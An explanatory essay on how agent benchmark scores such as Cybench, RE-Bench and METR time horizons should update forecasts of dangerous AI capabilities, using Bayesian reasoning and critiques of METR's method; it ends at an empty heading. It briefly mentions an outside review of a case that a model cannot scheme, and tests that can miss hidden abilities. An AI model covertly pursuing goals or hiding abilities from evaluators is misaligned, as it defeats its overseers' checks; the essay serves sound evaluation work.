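# How much agent benchmark results should change forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

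## What is being forecast, and what the tests measure

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. A chatbot that answers a question in one reply is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when a program called a scaffold passes its commands to a computer and feeds back the output so that the model can choose its next step. Any test of an agent therefore measures the model and scaffold together. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model.

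Governments, AI companies and researchers also use these scores to predict when AI systems will have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would let a system, or someone using it, cause large-scale harm. Much of the discussion concerns help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the automation of AI research, which could bring every other capability sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the developers whose safety frameworks already call for stronger safeguards once a model shows particular dangerous capabilities, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Safeguards take time to build, so it helps to know in advance when a capability is likely to arrive. A forecast here is a probability that someone attaches to a stated event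 happening by a stated date.

Many of the feared harms would come from people with AI help, so the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. A model with extensive knowledge of virology may give an experienced virologist very little uplift and a beginner a lot. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used this idea. As quoted by the research group Epoch AI, it rated a model "high" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if the model let an expert develop a novel threat, or if its help would enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a CBRN threat.

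### From a score to harm

A benchmark score bears on harm through a chain of four links:

1. A score on test tasks. The agent completes some share of the benchmark.
2. The ability behind the score. The agent can do tasks of that kind in general, including ones that are not in the test.
3. The same ability in real conditions. The agent can do them where nobody has tidied up the problem in advance.
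4. Harm in the world. Someone uses the ability, or the agent acts on its own, and the existing defences do not prevent the damage.

Suppose an agent breaks into 34 of 40 practice programs, each with a known flaw. Its training data may have included published solutions to some of them, in which case the score overstates its ability. Even if the ability is genuine, attacking a company's network differs from attacking a practice program. The network may have no usable flaw, success may require exploiting several flaws in a row, and a clumsy attempt can alert the defenders. An agent that can break into real networks still does no damage until someone directs it at one and gets past the defenders. Even then, the damage is attributable to AI only to the extent that the same attacker could not have done it with ordinary tools.

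In a hypothetical example of how uncertainty compounds, a forecaster who already has the score gives each of the three remaining links an 80% chance, assuming the one before it holds. The probability of harm by this route is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. This figure leaves out harm by other routes. A low score also does not rule out danger, because the test may have failed to bring out an ability the agent has.

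The evidence a forecaster needs depends on which link the forecast is about. The claim "a model will score 90% on Cybench by June" means that a model will solve 36 of the benchmark's 40 security puzzles. To judge it, a forecaster needs the current best score, the pace at which recent models have improved, and rough estimates of how many puzzles are faulty or extremely hard and how likely it is that a developer will run the test and publish the result. To judge the claim "AI will cause a major cyberattack by June", a forecaster needs to know who the attackers are, which models they can get, what they already do without AI, and how fast defenders repair flaws. The forecaster also needs definitions of "major" and "cause" that two people could apply to the same incident and agree. A forecaster can be nearly certain of the Cybench claim and put the attack at a few percent without contradiction.

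Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI in general, separating the first existence of a capability from its use in widespread products, and both from measurable effects on society. In their example, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct, since they are predicting different things. They add that dangerous capabilities can have consequences before wide deployment. One group with access and bad intentions might be enough, so the long delay historians find between electricity's invention and its economic effects offers little reassurance.

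Some forecasting questions fall between the links. The AI Digest, a publisher of explainers on AI, ran a survey in which people forecast AI progress over 2025, and Epoch AI later reviewed the answers. About half of the survey concerned benchmark scores. Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of cybersecurity risk from low to medium. Such a rating is a company's judgment about what its model could do in other people's hands, rather than a test score or an attack. Anyone who forecasts it has to predict how the company will judge the model as well as what the model will be able to do.

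### Five tests

Five tests come up repeatedly in forecasts of dangerous capabilities. They differ a good deal in what the AI system has to do and in what counts as success.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from the history of twelve open-source Python projects, with nearly half from the web framework Django. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the agent receives a project's code from before the maintainers fixed a certain bug, along with the written bug report, and has to change the code. An automatic scorer then confirms that the checks that failed because of the bug now pass, and that a set of checks that passed before still pass. The engineers who reviewed the problems estimated that someone familiar with the code could solve about nine in ten in less than an hour.

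RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, created it to track the automation of AI research. Typical problems are to speed up code that runs on a graphics chip, or to fine-tune (train further) the early language model GPT-2. The agent starts from working code and improves its performance as far as it can. Each problem measures performance differently, so METR converts the results to a common scale, where 0 is the starting code and 1 is the level that human experts reached, and then averages them. Scores can exceed 1, and Epoch AI calculates a theoretical maximum of about 1.82 from the limits for each problem. *PaperBench* (2025) points out that on most of the problems the agent can also run the scoring function while it works. Scientists seldom have such an exact and immediate measure of progress.

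*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes its 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of security specialists race to break into deliberately vulnerable programs and retrieve a secret string, the flag. In one example, a login page asks for one-time passwords. The supplied files leak a username and password, and a programming error lets an attacker bypass the one-time code, so an agent that spots both can log in and read the flag. In each round, the agent writes a command, the test environment executes it, and the output goes into the agent's memory for the next round. An agent scores 1 if it obtains the flag and 0 otherwise, though the researchers also split each task into smaller questions to allow partial credit. Every task comes with the time that the fastest human team needed in the original competition, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Zhang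 and colleagues consider well-chosen tasks of this kind effective proxies for real hacking, but they acknowledge that each one typically exercises a single skill and that real attacks may chain several weaknesses together.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each question presents an experiment, and the AI system has to work out what the problem was or what to do next. Of the questions, 221 include an image. Practising virologists wrote the questions, and other experts reviewed them without knowing who the writers were. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, then removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. A system scores by matching the answer that the experts agreed on, either in its own words or from multiple choices. Virologists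 also answered questions from their own specialities to provide a comparison. The test leaves out a small amount of material SecureBio judged too hazardous, and SecureBio stresses that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se", because the same methods are used in ordinary beneficial research.

This test requires answers but no actions, so it is not strictly an agent benchmark, although forecasters use its scores in much the same way. The number of questions also varies between reports, so two percentages under the same name may rest on quite different sets of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives the full benchmark as 279 questions but covers only the 107 without images.

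METR's suite of timed tasks covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and is unusual in that every task has an estimate of how long it takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. When METR lacks reliable times, as it often does for the longest tasks, it uses expert estimates or times from its own trial runs. METR (2026) counted 228 tasks in the January version of the suite, 31 of them estimated at eight hours or more, and had measured human times for only five of those 31.

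The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. From the results, METR calculates the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, so the time horizon measures how hard the work is. It doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended, as readers often assume, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, without the background knowledge of someone who works on the project every day. The suite includes tasks from RE-Bench, so a high RE-Bench score and a long time horizon are partly the same evidence, which a forecaster should not count twice.

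METR revised its measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, a model designs a new test for AI systems and METR's researchers score the design. No program can mark such work, so the result depends on the researchers' judgment.

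None of the five tests measures uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than without it. In each test the AI system works alone, and any humans included serve as a standard of comparison. Measuring uplift requires giving the system to some people, withholding it from others and comparing what they achieve.

### What a forecaster has to go on

Forecasters of dangerous capabilities draw on scores, trends and judgment. A score describes one system at one time. A trend is a series of scores, or of another quantity such as training compute, that the forecaster extends into the future. Judgment is anything people conclude without a formula. It may come from a survey of AI researchers, from a public platform such as Metaculus that combines many users' predictions, or from superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

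Sarma and colleagues describe the strengths and weaknesses of forecasting from trends, experts and crowds. Trends rest on observable data, but a trend line assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Experts know the technology at first hand but have no track record on events that have never happened. Crowds respond quickly to news and do well on precise short-term questions, but they may not do as well on distant, unprecedented ones. In practice the sources overlap. Someone has to choose which tests go into a trend and what year it starts, and experts who answer a survey have usually seen the charts. Forecasts toward the harm end of the chain depend more on judgment because there are few past events to plot.

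At one extreme of opinion on how much weight the scores deserve, people regard benchmark trends as the best evidence there is. Their favourite example is METR's chart of time horizons against release dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) notes that it has been called "the most important chart in the world". On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who now works at METR, and so is not a neutral party, calls human working time the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. The case for this view is reasonable. A forecaster can extend a trend line, wait a few months, and check whether the prediction was right. Anyone who sets the trends aside will probably have to rely on an intuition that nobody can check until the event has happened. Dangerous work also draws on ordinary skills such as programming and troubleshooting, so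 an agent that improves at all of these is probably improving at the dangerous work too.

People at the other extreme think that scores are weak evidence about danger, though they differ on which way scores mislead. Some worry that high scores exaggerate the danger. Epoch AI, which tracks many benchmarks itself, calls RE-Bench useful but describes its tasks as very "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A high score on RE-Bench therefore does not imply that AI research can be automated. METR's researchers likewise wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear", and they proposed the time horizon as a way to express performance in human terms.

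Other sceptics worry that low scores give false comfort. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that passing a test proves an agent has an ability, but failing proves very little, because better tools, prompts or further training might bring out what the testers missed. A score therefore gives a lower bound on the agent's ability but no upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart are equally doubtful about forecasting from tests. Developers hope to spot a milder "precursor" ability and act before the dangerous one arrives, but this works only if the precursor appears far enough ahead for someone to test for it. A single improvement in training could produce both at once.

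When agents fail most of a test, the main worry is that the testers have missed something the agents can do. Once agents pass nearly all of it, the main question becomes whether they can do the same outside the test.

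## How a test result changes a probability

Anyone forecasting whether a new model has a dangerous ability holds some opinion before seeing its scores. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how far a score should move that opinion. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the hypothesis is false.

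Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a model can break into well-defended company networks. A model with this ability would have a 95% chance of a high score on a hacking benchmark. A model without it would have a 60% chance, because ordinary programming skill is enough for most of the tasks. The likelihood ratio of a high score is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58. A high score would therefore raise the odds from 0.25 to about 0.40, which is a probability of about 28%.

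A high score raises the forecast only from 20% to 28%, even though models with the ability nearly always score high, because most models without it score high too. Of 100 models with a 20% forecast, 20 would have the ability, and 19 of those would score high. Of the 80 without it, 48 would also score high. So 19 of the 67 high scorers, or 28%, would have the ability. Only one of the 33 low scorers would have it, so a low score would cut the forecast to 3%.

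The weakest input is the 60%, the share of models without the ability that score high. To measure it, researchers would need a group of models known to lack the ability, and if they could identify those models, they would have little need for the benchmark. The forecast is also sensitive to this number. The same result would raise the forecast to 44% if only 30% of models without the ability scored high, and to 21% if 90% did.

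### Results that everyone expected

Before the score arrives, the forecaster in this example can already list the possible outcomes: a 67% chance of moving to 28% and a 33% chance of moving to 3%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 20%, exactly the current forecast. This holds for any coherent set of probabilities. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the principle its name and derived it in a few lines. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the result, and P(H|E) for the probability of H once E is known. Then:

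P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

A forecaster who expects their forecast to be higher, on average, after the test result should raise it today, because they already have information they aren't using.

The principle requires the expected change in a forecast to be zero, but the forecast can still be more likely to rise than to fall. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". This person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, which gives a current forecast of 42%. Learning whether GPT-6 is scary smart has an 80% chance of raising the forecast by 8 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32, so the expected change is zero.

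A useful bound follows from the equation. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so P(H) is at least P(H|E) × P(E), and dividing by P(E) gives:

P(H|E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

A high score that the forecaster thought 90% likely can raise a 20% forecast to at most 0.20 / 0.90, or 22%. Carlsmith's version of the same inequality is that people should see at most a 1-in-x chance that their own probability will later grow x-fold. Someone at 20% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 40%.

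The bound does not depend on how high the score is. If a model scores 92% on a benchmark where the trend pointed to 91%, a forecaster who knew the trend has almost no reason to change the forecast. A score of 30% where everyone expected 5% may be a good reason to change it, even though the model failed most of the tasks. However, surprise is necessary for a large update but not sufficient. If a surprising score is just as likely with the ability as without it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change.

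People sometimes become much more worried after seeing a model perform about as well as they had predicted. Carlsmith reports making this kind of mistake. An earlier Carlsmith report put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then at 65%, which implies a risk of only about 8% once such systems exist. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be far more frightened than that when facing them, so the 5% had been too low. A forecaster can run the same check on a benchmark by writing down, before the result, how likely each outcome is and what they would forecast after seeing it. If the average of those forecasts, weighted by the likelihood of each outcome, does not match the current forecast, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

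The bound applies only to someone who had thought about the result beforehand. A reader who has never followed AI may learn the score and the trend on the same day, and can reasonably change their probability a lot. An expert who makes a large change after a result that fits the trend is probably correcting an old mistake. In that case, Carlsmith advises admitting the error rather than staying consistent with the earlier probability.

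### Several benchmarks at once

Developers usually publish several scores at once. When Google released Gemini 3, for example, it published a table showing the model ahead of its rivals on nineteen benchmarks. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from such a table would wrongly treat each result as independent evidence.

If five benchmarks each have a likelihood ratio of 1.58, the product is about 9.9, which raises a 20% forecast to 71%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the scores are independent both among models that have the dangerous ability and among models that lack it. If general skill alone determines all five scores, a model that does well on one benchmark will do well on the others whether or not it is dangerous. The last four scores then add no information, and the forecast should stay at about 28%, where the first score put it.

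Between these extremes, the forecaster needs the ratio for each further benchmark given the earlier results. For example, a model with a high score on the first test might have a 98% chance of a high score on the next if it has the ability, and a 93% chance if it does not. The second ratio is then 1.05 instead of 1.58. Four more results of that strength bring the forecast to about 33%.

Real benchmarks share a common factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median correlation between two rankings is 0.73, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reduced the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to one capability number per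 model. That number alone accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

These figures somewhat overstate the overlap that matters for a single forecast, because they partly reflect release dates. As Epoch AI notes, METR's measurements run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. A forecaster already knows when a new model was released, and needs to know whether a model that beats expectations on one benchmark tends to beat them on others. Scores are less closely related among models from the same period. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share was 64% for models released from September 2024, when developers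 turned to models that reason at length before answering, but that group has only four models, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A forecaster with five similar benchmarks should therefore stay much closer to 28% than to 71%, and can go higher if the tests require quite different skills.

Why the factor exists also matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability makes models better at everything. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, and developers improve them together because customers want them all. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker pattern in the scores. Anthropic's Claude models do well on agent tasks but less well on vision and mathematics, which roughly matches what the company has worked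 on.

If the deep explanation is right, good scores in ordinary programming and science are also evidence of dangerous abilities that nobody has tested. The overlap that makes five benchmarks redundant also makes each of them useful for predicting results on a sixth. If the contingent explanation is right, an ability that no customer pays for may lag well behind the published scores, so a forecaster needs a test of that specific ability.

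### Along the chain to harm

The 28% is only the probability that the model has the hacking ability. To estimate the chance of a serious attack, a forecaster also has to estimate how much each step from ability to attack depends on the one before. Suppose that half of all models with the ability could use it against real networks, and that none of the others could. Suppose also that the chance of a serious attack within a year is 10% if the model can do this and, because attackers have other tools, 2% if it cannot.

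| Claim | Before the score | After a high score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | 20% | 28% | 1.58 |
| It works against real networks | 10% | 14% | 1.49 |
| A serious attack occurs within a year | 2.8% | 3.1% | 1.12 |

At each link, the change in probability equals the previous change multiplied by the difference between the later claim's probability if the earlier claim is true and its probability if the earlier claim is false. The 8.4-point rise in the first row becomes 8.4 × 0.5, or 4.2 points, in the second row and 4.2 × 0.08, or about a third of a point, in the third.

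Roche and Shogenji prove a general version of this in *Dwindling Confirmation*. They assume that each claim "screens off" the evidence from the next. For example, once we know whether the model can attack real networks, its benchmark score has no further bearing on whether an attack happens. Under that condition, the evidence never supports a later claim more strongly than an earlier one, and it supports the later claim less strongly except in some cases where one claim logically guarantees another. The result holds for all thirteen standard measures of evidential strength that they examine.

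The amount of support lost depends on the probabilities involved. Roche and Shogenji point out that evidence can make one claim about 100,000 times more probable, and that claim, if true, can make a second about 100,000 times more probable, yet the evidence raises the second claim's probability by only 1%. This can happen when the first claim starts out so improbable that its probability remains negligible even after the increase.

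Screening off can also fail. A widely reported score might attract criminals to a model or lead its developer to add safeguards. Either effect would change the chance of harm by a route outside the chain, so the forecaster has to account for it separately.

Few evaluators put numbers on these links. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers would reject. The reviewers recommend weighing evidence by how strongly it favours a claim, but give no numerical ratios because the required probabilities are highly subjective and the items of evidence overlap. They use verbal grades instead, which also weaken along the chain. They graded the tests of the model's stealth as moderate support for the narrower claim of inability,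 but only weak support for the claim that the model lacked the stealth of top human experts in real deployment.

### Passing and failing

In the hacking example, a low score was stronger evidence than a high one, since it cut the forecast from 20% to 3%. That drop depends on the assumption that a model with the ability scores low only 5% of the time. This is optimistic for a hard agent test, because poor tools or prompts can hide an ability.

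On a harder test, models without the ability might pass only 2% of the time, perhaps because they saw the solution in training. Models with the ability might pass half the time because the testers' elicitation (their work to get the best performance out of the model) is mediocre. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 25 and raises a 20% forecast to 86%. A failure has a ratio of 0.51 and lowers the same forecast to 11%. Better elicitation would make failures far more informative. If models with the ability passed 95% of the time, a failure would lower the 20% forecast to about 1%.

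The gap between mediocre and good elicitation can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) analyses red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system. If testers can reproduce a finding, and their procedure has a false-positive probability of ε, the likelihood ratio is 1/ε. A 1% false-positive rate gives a ratio of 100, which is enough to raise a forecast from 20% to 96%. When the behaviour is rare, finding nothing has a ratio close to 1 and barely changes the forecast, however many trials the testers run, because they would probably have found nothing whether or not the system was capable of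 the behaviour.

The same analysis shows that a single success can be decisive evidence that a system is able to do something harmful, but weak evidence of how often it will do so. One hypothesis might be that a system produces harmful output once in 1,000 attempts, and another that it does so half as often. In 520 trials, no harmful outputs would give a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for the higher rate, and one harmful output would give a ratio of 1.54. A 20% probability of the higher rate would then fall to 16% or rise to 28%, so neither result would change it much. If both rates were several times as high, one harmful output in 520 trials would even favour the lower rate, because more would be expected at the higher rate.

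When an AI agent fails a current test for a harmful capability, the result should lower the probability that it has that capability by only a limited amount. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

### Testing as an estimate of a lower bound

The highest level of danger that testers have found is only a lower bound on the true level. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a mathematical model for calculating how far this estimate may lag behind the true level.

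The model places danger on a single scale and assigns each level a test sensitivity, r, the rate at which the tests detect a system that has reached that level. The estimate is the highest level at which any test detects the ability. Tests above the system's true level always come back negative, so there are no false positives and the estimate can never be too high. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level y is:

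exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where the integral runs from y up to the system's true level. Each stretch of the scale gives the tests another opportunity to detect something, and the formula is the chance that they miss every one. When the sensitivity is constant, the estimate eventually falls short of the truth by 1/r levels on average.

Bova and colleagues then put a danger threshold at level 5 on a scale that ends at 10, and let AI systems advance one level per time step. If the tests are fairly weak but equally sensitive at every level, the chance of never detecting that a system has crossed the threshold is just under 10%. When tests do detect the crossing, they are 1.5 steps late on average. Quadrupling their sensitivity cuts the average delay to half a step. If the weak tests are much less sensitive above level 6, because nobody has built harder ones, the chance of missing the crossing rises to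 40%. If the threshold itself is in this poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 80%.

A forecaster can use these figures directly as likelihood ratios. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that a system has reached level 10 and an 80% chance that it is still below the threshold, and the tests find nothing. With even testing, the 20% should fall to about 2%. With few tests above level 6, it should fall only to about 9%, and if the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, only to about 17%. In all three cases, the testers would report the same result, that they found no dangerous ability.

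Moving all the tests to the high end of the scale would keep the estimate far too low until systems were already near or past the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a testing budget between abilities just beyond those already found and more severe ones further off. They also find that starting late leaves less time to build tests and less data on how fast danger is rising. In their simulation of competing developers, spending on new tests falls early, while the existing tests still work well. The estimate stays accurate for a time and then falls far below the true level of danger around the threshold, which may mislead people who had come to trust it. Flat test results may therefore mean only that there are no tests for more severe abilities.

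The numbers are illustrative, and the assumptions are strong. Real tests produce false positives, and danger probably has more than one dimension. Bova and colleagues also examined published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that the sensitivity of the tests is hard to infer from such reports. Without knowing a test's sensitivity, a forecaster cannot calculate how much reassurance to take from a model failing it.

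## How much one agent score reveals about ability

METR publishes the code and data behind its time horizons, and several outsiders have reanalysed them, so the time horizon is a good case for judging how far to trust a single number about an agent's ability. Some errors shift a horizon by 10%, while others could multiply it by more than 20.

### From test runs to a time horizon

METR starts with the human times described earlier, and gives its testers the same instructions and tools as the agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the shortest example is picking the shell script out of a list of four files, which takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

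METR next adjusts the agent's scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then does six independent runs of the agent on every task in the main suite. If a task has a graded score, METR picks a pass mark that represents human performance.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer. The probability that the agent passes a task that takes a human time t is:

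p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number h is the 50% time horizon, since t = h makes the probability 1/2. The number β sets how steeply success falls with the logarithm of human time. A computer searches for the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

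horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The 80% horizons in METR's original data were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

In a hypothetical fit, two agents each make 20 attempts at tasks of three lengths. Their results are identical except that agent B fails two of the easiest attempts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on 15-minute tasks | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
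| Passes on 1-hour tasks | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Passes on 4-hour tasks | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Fitted β | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| 50% time horizon | 5.1 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 2.0 hours | 1.3 hours |

Agent B did worse but got the longer 50% horizon. Its failures on easy tasks flatten the best-fitting curve, so the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Both agents' horizons are longer than the longest task in the test, where no results constrain the curves.

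The same thing happens with real models. In a METR note (2026), Alexander Barry took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model whose horizon was near the upper end of the suite's task lengths, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although the new results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. One remedy is to give all models the same β. Of the curves Barry tried, the one with a shared β best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

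An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours usually passes or fails a given two-hour task consistently, rather than having an even chance on each one. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes passed every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a similar pattern in METR's data for 26 AI systems. All the runs passed or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Running the same task again therefore adds much less information than trying a new task.

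### The luck of the tasks

METR measures how much the choice of tasks matters by drawing thousands of random samples from its own task families, tasks and runs, and recalculating the horizon for each sample. The published interval covers the middle 95% of the results. It has usually ranged from about half to about twice the central estimate, and has been wider for the strongest models.

The width of the interval greatly affects how much a forecast should change. Suppose a forecaster gives a new model an 80% chance of a true horizon of 8 hours, which would fit the trend, and a 20% chance of 16 hours. METR then measures 16 hours. Assume that measurement errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the interval extends a factor of two either way, this result is 6.8 times as likely with a true horizon of 16 hours as with 8, and the 20% rises to 63%. If the interval extends a factor of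 four either way, the ratio is 1.6 and the 20% rises only to 29%.

Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, because a suite with many tasks that happen to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon. But Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Kwa's note on the limits of the method (METR, 2026) reports an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. Kwa had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

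Changing the task suite can change a model's measured horizon even when the model stays the same. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also made a small change to its testing software, but this accounts for little of the difference.

### The human times

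METR calculates its published intervals as if the human time for each task were exact. Barry checked this assumption by comparing different people's attempts at the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with later timings. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the best available figure for the task, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. The human times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks are estimates rather than measurements.

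Random errors of this size give agents too much credit for passing the longest tasks. A task can be listed among the longest because it is long or because someone overestimated it, so the tasks with the longest listed times take less time, on average, than listed. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the data, observing how the horizons changed, and projecting back to zero noise. The correction might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

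Counting failed human attempts would shift the horizons in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, but when a person gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa's reason for leaving them out is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Given both corrections, it is unclear whether METR's treatment of human times makes current horizons too long or too short.

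The testers' lack of background knowledge has a clearer effect, which METR measured on a few problems from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied everywhere, an agent with an eight-hour horizon could replace about 27 to 96 minutes of an experienced maintainer's work. The sample is too small to show that the ratio holds for other tasks, but METR agrees that its human times are probably longer than a working expert would need.

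Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems passed it, then compared this with the human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Correcting for this matters most for models of the GPT-4 generation and hardly changes the strongest models' curves. But nobody knows how steep the scale will be beyond 30 hours, so future gains in horizon could also be misread.

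An agent's horizon in one subject also does not establish its horizon in another. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. A forecaster worried about laboratory work therefore cannot infer an agent's ability there from its software horizon.

### Elicitation and the computing budget

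Poor elicitation makes a model's measured horizon too short, but the size of the effect varies. The new scaffold described earlier greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on one kind of software flaw. METR saw smaller changes when it replaced its own testing software with Inspect, a system from the UK's AI Security Institute, and reran five models on the same tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of these differences are due to chance, although GPT-4o and o3 passed significantly more tasks with the old software. On the enlarged suite, o3's two horizons were three minutes apart.

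These comparisons suggest that two competent scaffolds give similar horizons, at least when neither team has a special reason to push the model further. The comparisons cannot show what a determined attacker would achieve after months of work on a single kind of task. When METR adjusts a scaffold, it aims only to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability.

The computing budget works in the same direction. METR limits the time and the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each run, and checks afterwards whether the agent had enough tokens. A user with more money can set a higher limit or try again. If an agent has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the gain is smaller, because an agent that fails a task once usually fails it every time, and because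 someone has to recognise which attempt worked. Recognising success is often easy in hacking, but in research it may take longer than the work itself.

A forecaster should therefore consider how much the model's user can spend. A horizon measured at ordinary cost is a reasonable guide to what most users can get from a model, but it is closer to a minimum for what a well-funded group can get.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

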